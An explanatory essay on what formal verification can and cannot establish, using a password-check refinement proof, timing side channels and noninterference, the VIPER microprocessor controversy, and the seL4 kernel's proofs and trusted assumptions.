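# Can formal verification show that a real system upholds the abstractions in its specification?

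## What it means for a system to uphold an abstraction

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software or hardware behaves as its designers intend. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers, operating systems and cryptographic code, and more recently to trained neural networks. Testing checks whether a system gives the expected results on some inputs, while a proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to try. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the system, and computer scientists have argued since at least the 1980s about how much of the certainty carries over to the system itself.

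Most such proofs are about an abstraction, a simplified account of a system that its users and designers rely on while ignoring the details beneath it. For example, a person who saves a document sees the file as a sequence of bytes that stays the same until somebody changes it. Lampson (2020) points out in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* that this account hides data blocks, index blocks, caches, storage allocators and crash recovery mechanisms. The file system upholds the abstraction if all these parts together still behave like a plain sequence of bytes in every combination of circumstances.

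To prove that a system upholds an abstraction, engineers express the abstraction as a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the system must do or must never do. The implementation is what programmers or chip designers build to meet it. Because nobody can reason formally about a physical machine directly, verifiers also write a model, a mathematical description of the program, machine or world, and prove theorems about that. A model of a program usually consists of states (the values of all its variables) and steps (the rules for getting from one state to the next), and an execution is a sequence of states that follows the rules. The proofs are long and tedious, and people make mistakes in them, so verifiers write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that checks each step.

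### Refinement, worked on a password check

Suppose every password on a system consists of eight lower-case letters. The one-line specification of the password check requires it to return true exactly when the guess matches the stored password. A beginner might implement the check like this.

```
i = 0
while i < 8:
    if guess[i] != password[i]:
        return false
    i = i + 1
return true
```

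The program compares letters from the left and stops at the first wrong one. It looks correct, but testing could never confirm this because there are about 4.4 × 10^22 pairs of guess and password. The usual method of proof is refinement, which means showing that the higher-level description allows every behaviour of the lower-level one. The converse need not hold, because a specification may leave choices for the implementation to make. In Lampson's formulation, the behaviours of the code are a subset of those of the specification.

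Refinement compares two state machines. The abstract machine for the password check is either waiting or has answered. Its single step moves it from waiting to answered and sets the answer to true if the strings match and false otherwise. The concrete machine also has the counter i and needs up to nine steps to finish. An abstraction function, f, maps each concrete state to the abstract state it represents. Until the program returns, f maps its state to "waiting", whatever the value of i. After that, f maps its state to "answered", with the answer the program returned. Tony Hoare introduced abstraction functions for programs that turn an input into an output. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, set out a general theory for systems that keep running.

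The proof must establish two conditions, which *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) spells out. First, f must map every starting state of the concrete machine to a starting state of the abstract machine. Second, whenever the concrete machine can step from c to c′, either the abstract machine can step from f(c) to f(c′), or f(c) and f(c′) are the same state and the abstract machine stands still, which Lamport and Merz call a stuttering step.

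The starting condition holds because the program begins without having returned and the abstract machine begins in "waiting". When the letters at position i agree, the program adds one to i. Both states map to "waiting", so the abstract machine stutters. When the letters differ, the program returns false, and the abstract machine's one step also gives false because the strings do not match. When i reaches 8, the program returns true, but the proof cannot handle this case yet. In a state where i is 8 but the strings differ in their first letter, the program would return true and the abstract machine false. No execution reaches that state, but the proof needs to show why.

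The reason is an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that the first i letters of the guess and the password agree. This is trivially true at i = 0, and the only step that raises i does so after finding one more matching letter. So when i is 8, all eight letters agree, and true is the correct answer. Lamport and Merz face the same problem with a system that outputs the average of the numbers it has received. Their abstract version stores a running sum and a count, while the lower-level version stores the whole list, and the mapping computes the sum and length of the list (leaving out any number still awaiting its output). The proof fails for lists containing something that is not a number, so it needs an invariant that excludes them.

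The rest of the proof is by induction. The first state of any execution maps to a starting state of the abstract machine, and each further step either extends the matching abstract execution or leaves it unchanged. Every execution of the program therefore corresponds to one that the specification allows, so checking three kinds of step covers all 4.4 × 10^22 pairs. A program that loops forever and never answers would also pass this test, because the abstract machine can stutter forever. Verifiers therefore prove termination separately, which is easy here because 8 − i shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Together, these proofs establish that the password check has functional correctness, the property that a system's outputs and state changes always match its specification.

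Refinements also chain together. If machine code refines source code, source code refines a design, and the design refines the specification, then the machine code refines the specification. Large verification projects depend on this, since few people could relate a page of machine code directly to a statement about files.

Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. Engineers who want a proof write their programs with bounded loops and simple invariants so that they can find one.

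### The same program with a stopwatch

Suppose the stored password is "kingdoms". The guess "aaaaaaaa" fails after one comparison, while "kaaaaaaa" fails after two and so takes slightly longer. An attacker who can time the answers tries each of the 26 possible first letters, keeps the one that took longest, and repeats this for each following letter until the last, where the right choice lets the attacker in. This takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, whereas an attacker without the timing would have to search up to 26^8 = 208,827,064,576. A ninth letter would add at most 26 guesses to the timing attack, but would multiply the search without timing by 26. Real timings are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat each guess and average the times, which multiplies the work by some constant but does not prevent the attack.

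Tenex, an early time-sharing operating system, had such a letter-by-letter leak, according to the security project Openwall, and paging (moving blocks of memory to and from disk) made it worse.

The proof of the password check is correct, but its theorem covers only the answers the check gives, and its model has a counter and two strings and no clock. Timing is a side channel, a way for information to leak through something the model leaves out. Lampson also lists power consumption, cache allocation, sound and electromagnetic radiation as side channels, and advises anyone who cares about them not to share resources.

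Cryptographers usually have to share resources, so they write constant-time code instead. *Constant-time programming*, a guide to checking code in the cryptographic language Jasmin, defines a program as constant-time when neither its control flow nor the memory addresses it reads and writes depend on secrets. Despite the name, this definition does not mention duration. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, make the definition precise by adding a leakage trace to the model. The trace records each memory address the program touches and the outcome of each branch, but not the values it reads or writes. A deterministic program is constant-time if any two executions with the same public inputs produce identical leakage traces, whatever the secrets.

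The beginner's password check fails. With the guess "kaaaaaaa", the trace contains a match and then a mismatch if the password is "kingdoms", but starts with a mismatch if the password is "mountain". Comparing all eight letters every time fixes this.

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 7:
    diff = diff OR (guess[i] XOR password[i])
return (diff == 0)
```

XOR gives zero exactly when two letters are equal, and OR preserves any difference, so diff ends at zero only if every letter matches. The program now accesses the same addresses in the same order for every password. Both this version and the leaky one refine the same one-line specification, so a compiler proved only functionally correct could optimise the safe program back into the leaky one without violating its proof.

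The definition still relies on a guess about what hardware leaks. Jasmin's ordinary checker rejects a program that branches on a secret or uses one to pick an entry from a table, even a public table. It accepts an instruction that counts the leading zeros of a secret number, but a stricter mode rejects it because the instruction is not on the list of those whose timing is independent of their data. Some processors also leak through optimisations that no such trace records, as the Spectre attacks showed.

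### Comparing executions

Constant-time execution is a special case of noninterference, the property that changing secret data never changes what an unauthorised observer sees. Strict noninterference would rule out the password check, because changing the password changes which guess is accepted. The designer wants a weaker property, that an outsider learns whether a guess is correct and nothing else. If two passwords give the same answer to a guess, the outsider should have no other way to tell them apart. Many real systems need to allow some leaks like this, and deciding exactly which ones to allow is part of writing the specification.

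Conoly and colleagues give a small example of how easy it is to state this property incorrectly. A program reads a username, which it may leak, and a passphrase, which it may not. Their specification requires a single function f, chosen before the passphrase, such that the leakage trace equals f(username) for every passphrase. If f could vary with the passphrase, it could be the constant function that returns the passphrase, and a program that leaks everything would satisfy the formula.

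Functional correctness is a property of single executions, so one can tell from one run of the password check whether its answer was right. Noninterference requires comparing runs, because no single run shows whether the running time depends on the password. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave that name to requirements on the whole set of a system's executions. The distinction explains why refinement can lose security. Refinement keeps a subset of the executions the specification allows, so any property that holds for every allowed execution still holds, but a hyperproperty may not. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily. An outsider who sees a 1 learns nothing, since the system could have produced it whatever the secret was. A refinement that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs the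 specification allowed, but it reveals the secret because the system can no longer output the other value.

Some hyperproperties survive refinement. If the policy is that no two executions with the same public inputs may look different to an outsider, then removing executions cannot create a pair that violates it. But this protects only what the specification treats as visible, and an implementation nearly always makes more visible. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, describe an operating system in which thread 1 may send messages to thread 2, but nothing may flow back. In one version of the send operation, the sender gets an error when the receiver's queue is full. Thread 2 can then signal to thread 1 by emptying its queue or leaving it full. An ordinary refinement proof compares the messages in the queues but ignores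 the error code, so it succeeds for this version as well as for one that silently drops the message.

The same system has a subtler leak. Before checking whether a message is permissible, the insecure version adds one to a counter of attempts, then subtracts one if the check fails. A failed check leaves the counter unchanged, but a thread on another processor core can read it before it is restored. Sun and colleagues therefore strengthen refinement by requiring that each implementation step either be invisible to the observers or correspond to an abstract step that is equally visible and has the same status under the security policy. Under that condition, a proof that the specification is secure also applies to the implementation. They applied the method in Isabelle to the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for partitioned operating systems. They found two covert channels that earlier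 researchers had reported in the single-core version, and proved a revised design secure. However, the observers in their model cannot measure time, so this stronger refinement would also miss the password leak.

Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, use self-composition to prove such comparisons with the old tools. They run two copies of the system side by side and treat the pair as one system. "The two leakage traces are equal" is then an ordinary property of a single execution of the pair. For the repaired password check, both copies start with the same guess and different passwords, and the invariant to prove is that their counters and traces stay equal. The same proof fails for the beginner's version at the first letter that matches one password but not the other.

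### Where assurance can fail

A theorem that looks correct can be misleading if the specification does not capture what people wanted, the model does not describe the real system, or the proof checker accepted a bad proof.

Nobody can prove that a specification matches an intention. Lampson asks, "What standard would you judge it against?" and recommends keeping specifications short enough to understand. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification of sorting that requires only an ordered output. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, gives a less obvious example involving leftpad, a function that pads text to a given width. The verified Lean version adds too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter that carries several marks, because its specification concerns the length of the string as Lean counts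 it, while users care about the width on the screen. A proof can still be useful after such an omission is found. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* compares verification to a ratchet: when engineers discover that their cryptographic code leaks information through timing, they can fix it, add the missing property to the specification and prove it, and keep the assurance they already had about the outputs.

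A proof about a model of a system may not hold for the system itself. A well-known textbook proof of binary search, a method for finding an entry in a sorted list, treated integers as unbounded. Machine integers have a fixed size, so on a large enough list the sum of two positions overflows. In *Mind the Gap*, Beckert, Bruns and Grebing examined a similar gap in the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products, as it stood around 2010. At its highest level, the standard required formal proofs connecting the security policy to a functional specification and that specification to a high-level design, but it did not require a proof that the code conformed to those documents.

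The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the theorem to hold of the real system but is not itself proved. For a proof about the source text of the password check, it includes the compiler, the operating system and the processor. A proof about machine code, the instructions the processor executes, removes the compiler from the list. Conoly and colleagues prove their theorems at that level, so nobody has to trust their source language or compiler. They still trust their description of what each instruction does and leaks, and they left proofs about processors for later. Verified tools also have a trusted base. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, was written in Coq and automatically translated into OCaml to run, but neither the translator nor the OCaml compiler had a proof. Good verification projects publish a list of what they trust, as the project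 for the seL4 operating-system kernel did.

The proof checker also belongs on the list. A soundness bug is a fault in a proof checker or verifier that lets it accept a false statement, and researchers have found real ones. Computer Things describes them as by far the rarest way for verified code to go wrong. A more mundane danger is that most proof assistants have a command for accepting a statement without proof, which is useful while work is in progress but easy to forget to remove.

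A wrong specification can't always be clearly distinguished from a wrong model, and the password check is an example. The specification was arguably wrong because it contained no secrecy requirement. But if the designer had added a requirement that an outsider learn only the check's answer, the leaky program would still have satisfied it in a model without a clock. The result would have been a valid proof of secrecy for a program whose password an outsider can find in 208 guesses. Exposing the fault requires changing both the specification and the model.

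So we learn little about a system from the word "verified" alone. To judge a verified system, we need to answer four questions. Which abstraction did its makers promise to the people who rely on it? What did they prove, and about which description of the system? What did they assume about everything else? And what happened when other people ran, tested or attacked the system?

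## The VIPER microprocessor and the dispute over what "proved" means

John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw designed VIPER, a 32-bit microprocessor, in the mid-1980s at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory. They intended it for equipment whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. Cullyer explained in *Hardware integrity* that commercial chips were unsuitable because manufacturers documented their instruction sets imprecisely and changed a chip's design and behaviour while it was still on sale. VIPER's users would instead get a mathematical definition of each instruction, which the chip would follow exactly.

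The designers kept VIPER simple enough to reason about. It had few instructions and no interrupts (signals that make a processor break off its current task), and it halted on an illegal instruction, an unexpected arithmetic overflow or a memory that took too long to respond.

The publicity was enthusiastic. *The Viper microprocessor* (Dettmer, 1986) described the design to engineers as a major advance in the use of mathematics to verify logic. A 1987 brochure from Charter Technologies, a licensee of VIPER technology, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". RSRE's own registration form for a VIPER symposium made the same claim.

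### Four descriptions of one chip

RSRE described VIPER at four levels. The top level is a single function, NEXT, which takes the contents of the memory and registers and returns their contents after one instruction. The major-state level splits each instruction into phases, such as fetching it, reading memory and doing arithmetic. The block level describes parts such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), and a drawing shows how they connect. The lowest level is the circuit of logic gates, which the manufacturers Marconi and Plessey produced from the block descriptions. A proof that the gates implement the instruction set had to show that each level refines the one above it.

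RSRE hired Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge to do the upper part in HOL, a proof assistant developed there. NASA later commissioned a review of the whole effort, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991). The reviewers worked for Computational Logic, a Texas company with its own verified processor, the FM8502. They found the following:

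| Link | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major states | Cullyer wrote a proof by hand | Invalid, because the major-state description was wrong |
| Top level to corrected major states | Cohn wrote a proof in HOL | Complete |
| Top level to blocks | Cohn began a proof in HOL | Unfinished |
| Blocks to gates | RSRE ran simulations | No formal proof |

One of the mistakes Cohn found in the major-state description concerned the check for illegal instructions. The processor was supposed to check the instruction it had just fetched, but the description made it check the previous one. The manufactured chips did not have this fault because they weren't built from that description.

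Cohn's completed proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. But it would have succeeded whatever the ALU computed, because both descriptions represented the ALU by the same formula, which the proof never had to evaluate.

The block level did deal with arithmetic, so Cohn tried to connect it directly to NEXT. She first had to turn RSRE's drawing into logic, and guessed some of the connections from the names of the lines. At first she swapped two names, and derived plausible results from the wrong circuit until she happened to notice the mistake. She eventually worked out what every type of instruction did to the registers in the block model, but did not prove that these results matched NEXT.

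To add two 32-bit words, for example, NEXT extends them to 33 bits, sums them and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the result. The block model sums the words without extending them and also keeps the lowest 32 bits. The results must agree, because the lowest 32 bits of a sum depend only on the lowest 32 bits of the numbers added. But HOL had no library of theorems about bit strings from which to prove this, and for some other instructions the agreement was much less obvious.

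For the link from blocks to gates, RSRE used a method called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is low, the output is low regardless of the other, so one simulation with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. RSRE simulated more than 6,000 such patterns but never proved that they covered every possible input. The method could not handle the whole 32-bit ALU, so engineers simulated the ALU in 4-bit slices and argued informally that the slices worked together. In 1989 RSRE repeated the low-level check with a better tool, which confirmed most of the latest design. Cohn's link above that level remained unfinished.

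Brock and Hunt also found a gap in the specification itself. NEXT defined addition on strings of bits and never related it to addition of integers. To prove that a VIPER program correctly added two integers, a programmer would have needed an abstraction function from 32-bit words to integers, which RSRE had not supplied. NEXT also left out resets and memory timeouts, although halting on a timeout was one of the chip's safety features. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified".

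### Cohn's objection and the lawsuit

Cohn had already objected to the publicity in a draft of *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). She pointed out that a proof concerns only descriptions of a chip and of its designers' intentions, and that nobody can prove those descriptions accurate. She was willing to excuse as loose wording the claim that RSRE had proved "the chip" correct. But another advertisement said that the gate-level design had been proved, and she knew of no formal proof at or near that level.

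Cohn also worried that assumptions would get lost. Her analysis of the block model assumed that nobody reset the processor in the middle of an instruction and that the memory always responded in time. Such conditions are explicit in a formal theorem but easily left out of an advertisement. She wanted anyone who called a device verified to say at what level it had been verified. She guessed that proofs about abstract designs still contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems, which also depends on factors such as staff training and mechanical parts.

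Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, largely agreed with the Brock and Hunt report in his foreword to it. He was confident in the chip because of simulation, testing and careful informal argument, but accepted that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device.

In 1991 Charter Technologies sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented what had been proved about VIPER. The ministry contested the claim, but Charter went into liquidation before trial, so no court ruled on it.

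In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) saw the controversy as involving a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". RSRE and Cohn did disagree about this. RSRE counted its simulations as proof, while Cohn reserved the word for a sequence of valid inferences. But the advertised claim met neither definition, because RSRE had not shown that its simulations were exhaustive and nobody had finished the link above them.

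### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists had been arguing about program proofs for years before VIPER. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians rarely trust a theorem because somebody has written out a formal deduction. They trust it after colleagues have listened to the proof, referees have read it, and other people have restated, generalised and used the theorem. This process is slow and fallible, but it can catch errors. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician, Heawood, found a fatal flaw.

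De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs get no such scrutiny because they are long, shallow and so boring that nobody will read them. They also doubted that proofs of small programs could be combined into a proof of a large one, since changing a single line can break a program in unpredictable ways. They predicted that no verifier would ever print "VERIFIED" for a complex real-life program.

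Communications of the ACM, which had published the article, printed replies that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Leslie Lamport objected that a general election cannot decide whether a theorem is correct. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, compared verifiers to compilers, whose machine code programmers trust without reading it. He added that once a subroutine is proved correct, proofs about programs that call it can rely on its specification, and most of them remain valid when another part of the program changes. He admitted that the cost was still hideous, at about $10,000 for a two-page program that wrote cheques. The original authors replied that there was no objective evidence that proofs worked as well as ordinary testing, which was a fair complaint in 1979.

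VIPER later provided a little evidence for Maurer's view. People could read Cullyer's hand proof, but Cohn's work with a proof assistant exposed the errors. Machine checking has since answered most of the objection about boredom. A proof assistant will check millions of dull steps, so people need to read only the theorem and the definitions and assumptions behind it. The prediction about real systems has also failed, as the later proof of the seL4 kernel shows.

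But De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that the step from an informal requirement to a formal specification is itself informal, and no proof assistant can check it. HOL accepted Cohn's deductions about a circuit with two lines swapped because they were valid for that circuit. She suggested a social remedy, in which VIPER's designers would read the verifier's description of their design and might spot such mistakes.

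### The moon over Greenland

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, addressed a similar gap at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He recounts that on 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officials assessing the threat doubted the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a correctness proof would probably not have revealed the problem, because the designers had not thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification too.

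Smith argued that every program relies on a model of the part of the world it deals with. A correctness proof shows that the program agrees with a specification written in terms of the same model, but not that the model fits the world. Running a simulation does not show this either, because the simulator also uses a model. Smith thought that no theory of the relationship between models and the world existed, and he therefore proposed replacing "correctness" with "relative consistency".

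Fixing a weak specification can also take more than one attempt. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further. He accepted that people can prove theorems about algorithms, which are logical structures. But he argued that a running program has physical effects, which people can learn about only by experience, so verification could not guarantee the program's performance even in theory.

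Verifiers were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a protest letter in Communications of the ACM, accused Fetzer of attacking a goal verifiers did not have, an absolute guarantee. The accusation was not entirely fair, given how people had advertised VIPER. Lamport later conceded, in a comment on his own *Letter to the Editor*, that verification had quite a few naive proponents in 1979.

Ladkin (2019), in a mailing-list message headed *Fetzer*, refuted in a few lines the literal claim that no program can be verified. Every program provably satisfies a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", so verification is possible. But users learn nothing from a specification that allows everything, and Fetzer's argument still applies to specifications that rule something out.

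The logician Jon Barwise gave a better reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which treats verification as ordinary applied mathematics. We can learn about the world from a theorem about a model if the model fits closely enough. Nobody can prove the fit, but people can have good evidence for it, and engineers and scientists rely on such evidence all the time. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, since people build the machines and know how they work. He also quotes Bevier, Smith and Young, three defenders of verification, who argued that denying any useful relation between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart would make physical science impossible.

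This reply accepts Fetzer's premise but removes most of its force as an objection to verification. We can't be certain that a verified program will run correctly on a real chip, but we can't be certain that anything else engineers build will work either. To guard against physical breakdown, VIPER's designers provided for two processors to run side by side and halt if their results differed.

Smith's problem is harder to solve through engineering. Two identical processors would both have misidentified the moon as missiles. Barwise agreed that a system's users and surroundings are far harder to model than a computer. Similar disputes about models of the physical world have since arisen in AI safety. More powerful proof tools allow more detailed models, but people still have to think of what to include. For example, the FM8502's verifiers included resets and arbitrary memory delays, both of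 which NEXT omitted.

### How much an unfinished proof is worth

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (2025) that verification comes in degrees. Someone verifying a sorting program can first prove that the output contains the same records as the input, then that they are in order, and leave real-time performance to testing. Each result is useful on its own. He thinks that projects like VIPER and seL4 can never be complete, because one could always replace the model of the hardware with a more detailed one, all the way down to particle physics. Testing remains necessary because it checks the model.

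On this view Cohn made real progress, and the mistake was to advertise her work as a finished proof. This seems right, but sorting is a favourable example because each theorem is about the program that people will run. VIPER's proofs were supposed to form a chain from the instruction set down to the gates, and such a chain shows something about the gates only if every link holds. Cohn completed one link at the top, and no proof connected it to anything below. Her work helped RSRE correct its descriptions, but a customer who wanted to know whether the chip could add had to rely on simulation and testing.

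## The seL4 kernel: a proof and its list of assumptions

seL4's developers completed the kind of chain that VIPER's verifiers left unfinished, but for an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. It gives every other program an address space (memory that appears to belong to that program alone), shares out processor time and passes messages. Programmers rely on the abstraction that no other program can read or change their program's data without permission. One fault in the kernel can break this abstraction for every program, because nothing else on the machine restrains the kernel.

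seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept it small by moving device drivers and most other services into ordinary programs. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, and the University of New South Wales wrote it and verified it in Isabelle. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009. This is Isabelle's command for accepting a statement without proof, so nothing remained to be proved.

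### Capabilities

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a page of memory, a thread or a message port, and records what its holder may do with that object. The kernel stores the tokens in memory that programs cannot write to, so nobody can forge one. A program that wants to send a message names a slot in its own table of capabilities. If the slot holds a capability for a port with the right to send, the kernel delivers the message, and otherwise it returns an error.

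Free memory works the same way. A program that holds an "untyped" capability to a block of memory can turn the block into page tables, threads or other kernel objects, and can later reuse it for something else. This reuse is dangerous if somebody still holds a capability to an old object. For example, if a block that contained a thread now contains a page table, anyone who still holds a capability to the thread could alter the page table as if it were thread data, and perhaps give themselves access to the whole machine.

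To prevent this, the kernel keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and before reusing a block it checks that the block's capability has no children. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) outline in *seL4* why this quick check is enough. Every live object in the block has at least one capability pointing to it, and any such capability must descend from the block's own. So if the block's capability has no children, the block contains no live objects. References between objects also run in both directions, directly or indirectly, so no forgotten object elsewhere can still point into the block. Each of these statements is an invariant that the verifiers had to prove for every kernel operation.

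### From the specification to the C code

The 2009 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification uses sets, lists and trees to describe what each system call does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team first wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which they could run on a simulator, and then translated it automatically into Isabelle. The third is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand so that it would run fast.

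| Description | Size in its own language | Size in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | written directly in Isabelle | 4,900 lines |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 lines |
| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | 15,000 lines |

The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how the two specifications and the C code differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any runnable thread, or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches queues of threads from highest to lowest priority, and threads of equal priority take turns. The C code implements those queues with pointers.

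The verifiers proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. They used the method from the password check, but with a relation between concrete and abstract states instead of the abstraction function.

Between kernel calls, the model lets user programs make any change to the memory and registers they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. It follows that, if the assumptions hold, no system call can make the kernel crash, loop forever, overflow a buffer or follow a null pointer.

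What a theorem guarantees depends on which specification it is about. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification's definition of scheduling, although the computer would never do any work. Anyone who needs a guarantee about priorities has to rely on the theorem about the executable specification. Neither theorem limits how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports a separate analysis that established upper bounds on execution time for the kernel's machine code on an ARM11 processor.

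The C code needed a mathematical meaning before anyone could prove theorems about it. The team defined one for a large part of the language, modelling memory as a function from addresses to bytes. To stay within that part, the kernel's programmers avoided some common features, including "goto" statements, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable.

### What the proof cost and found

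The proof is about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or roughly 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues thought that a similar project using their methods would need about six person-years for the proof. They compared this with a high level of Common Criteria certification, which costs $10,000 per line by an industry rule of thumb. Certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million at that rate and provided much less assurance.

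Most of the work went into invariants, which took 80% of the effort on the upper refinement. That refinement took eight person-years, while the proof about the C code took less than three.

That upper refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of them corrected bugs, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. Before the main C verification work began, student projects and work on an x86 version had found 16 defects in the C code. The verification found another 144, mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that programmers had forgotten to update. For example, the Arm interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code compared the result with zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

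These figures are some of the objective evidence that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis found missing in 1979. However, student projects are not thorough tests, and better testing would have found more than 16 defects.

The project also provides evidence in their dispute with Maurer about whether a small change ruins a proof. Local optimisations took little effort to verify again. But when the team added a new kind of capability for replying to messages, they changed less than 5% of the code and spent about a person-year repairing the proof, because the new capabilities broke invariants throughout the kernel.

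### From C to machine code

In 2009 the verifiers still had to trust the compiler, GCC. They later used translation validation, which checks the compiler's output for one program instead of proving that the compiler translates every program correctly. A tool converts each C function and its machine code into a common mathematical form, and automatic solvers try to prove that both always produce the same results from the same inputs. If GCC miscompiles a function, the check fails. GCC bugs that affect only other programs do not matter.

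The check must be rerun for each new build and works only with certain compiler settings. It also adds the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR to the trusted computing base. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that these solvers offer less assurance than Isabelle or HOL4, the proof assistants the check also uses. However, a wrong kernel could pass only if GCC miscompiled a function and the tools then wrongly accepted it, which is much less likely than either mistake alone.

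This step also removes the 2009 theorem's assumption that the verifiers had read the C standard correctly. Once the machine code provably matches their mathematical version of the C program, any misreading of the standard no longer affects the theorem, because C is only an intermediate step in the proof.

The team first did this for 32-bit Arm. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the same result for RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have it.

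### Integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness alone does not show that programs are isolated from each other, since a specification could allow any program to overwrite anything. The verifiers therefore proved security theorems about the abstract specification and showed that they also hold for the code.

Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authority. Let P be a policy stating which components may alter which others' data, and let a be the component whose system call the kernel is handling. Write s(x) for the contents of location x before the call and s′(x) for its contents afterwards. In simplified form, the theorem is

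for every x, if s′(x) ≠ s(x), then P allows a to alter x.

The capabilities in the starting state must grant no more than P allows. The proof must also show that this still holds after the call, because otherwise a could acquire new authority in one call and use it in the next. The theorem does not protect a system designer who hands out capabilities carelessly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that two components are isolated only if neither has write access to the other. The Foundation also lists a proof of availability, which means that one application cannot interfere with another's access to resources.

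Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn data without authority. It requires comparing two executions, like the noninterference properties of the password check. Write s ~u t if the observer u can see no difference between states s and t. Suppose component a runs next in both executions, taking s to s′ and t to t′. The simplified theorem is

if s ~u t, and either P forbids information to flow from a to u or s ~a t, then s′ ~u t′.

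If P forbids the flow, u's view after the step is the same in both executions, even if a's data differs completely between s and t. If P allows the flow, the theorem guarantees this only when a's data is also the same in both executions. Induction extends the result from one step to any number.

Refinement preserves integrity but not always confidentiality, as Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit shows. The 2009 specification let the scheduler pick any runnable thread, so an implementation could have based its choice on a secret. The verifiers had to resolve such choices in the specification before they could prove that the C code preserves confidentiality.

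The confidentiality theorem also requires more of the system's designer. A security domain is a group of threads with its own time slots, and the theorem protects domains from each other but does not separate threads within a domain. The slots must follow a schedule fixed in advance, because a domain that could lengthen its own turn could use this to signal to the next one. Until 2026, the schedule had to be compiled into the kernel and could not change while the system ran. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a verified way to load schedules at run time. A system can now give its virtual machines long slots while they start up and shorter ones afterwards.

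### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of everything that could still go wrong despite the proof. It argues that these assumptions are not a defect, because checking a few specific items is much easier than checking many thousands of lines of code. This defence is reasonable if somebody does check them. In July 2026 the project fixed two faults, both years old, that had reached verified kernels through items on the list.

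**Assembly code.** About 340 lines of the 32-bit Arm kernel are in assembly, mainly to enter and leave the kernel and to control hardware. An earlier version of the list from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gave the figure as about 600. If this code failed to save and restore a register, one program could see or change another's values even if all the C code were correct.

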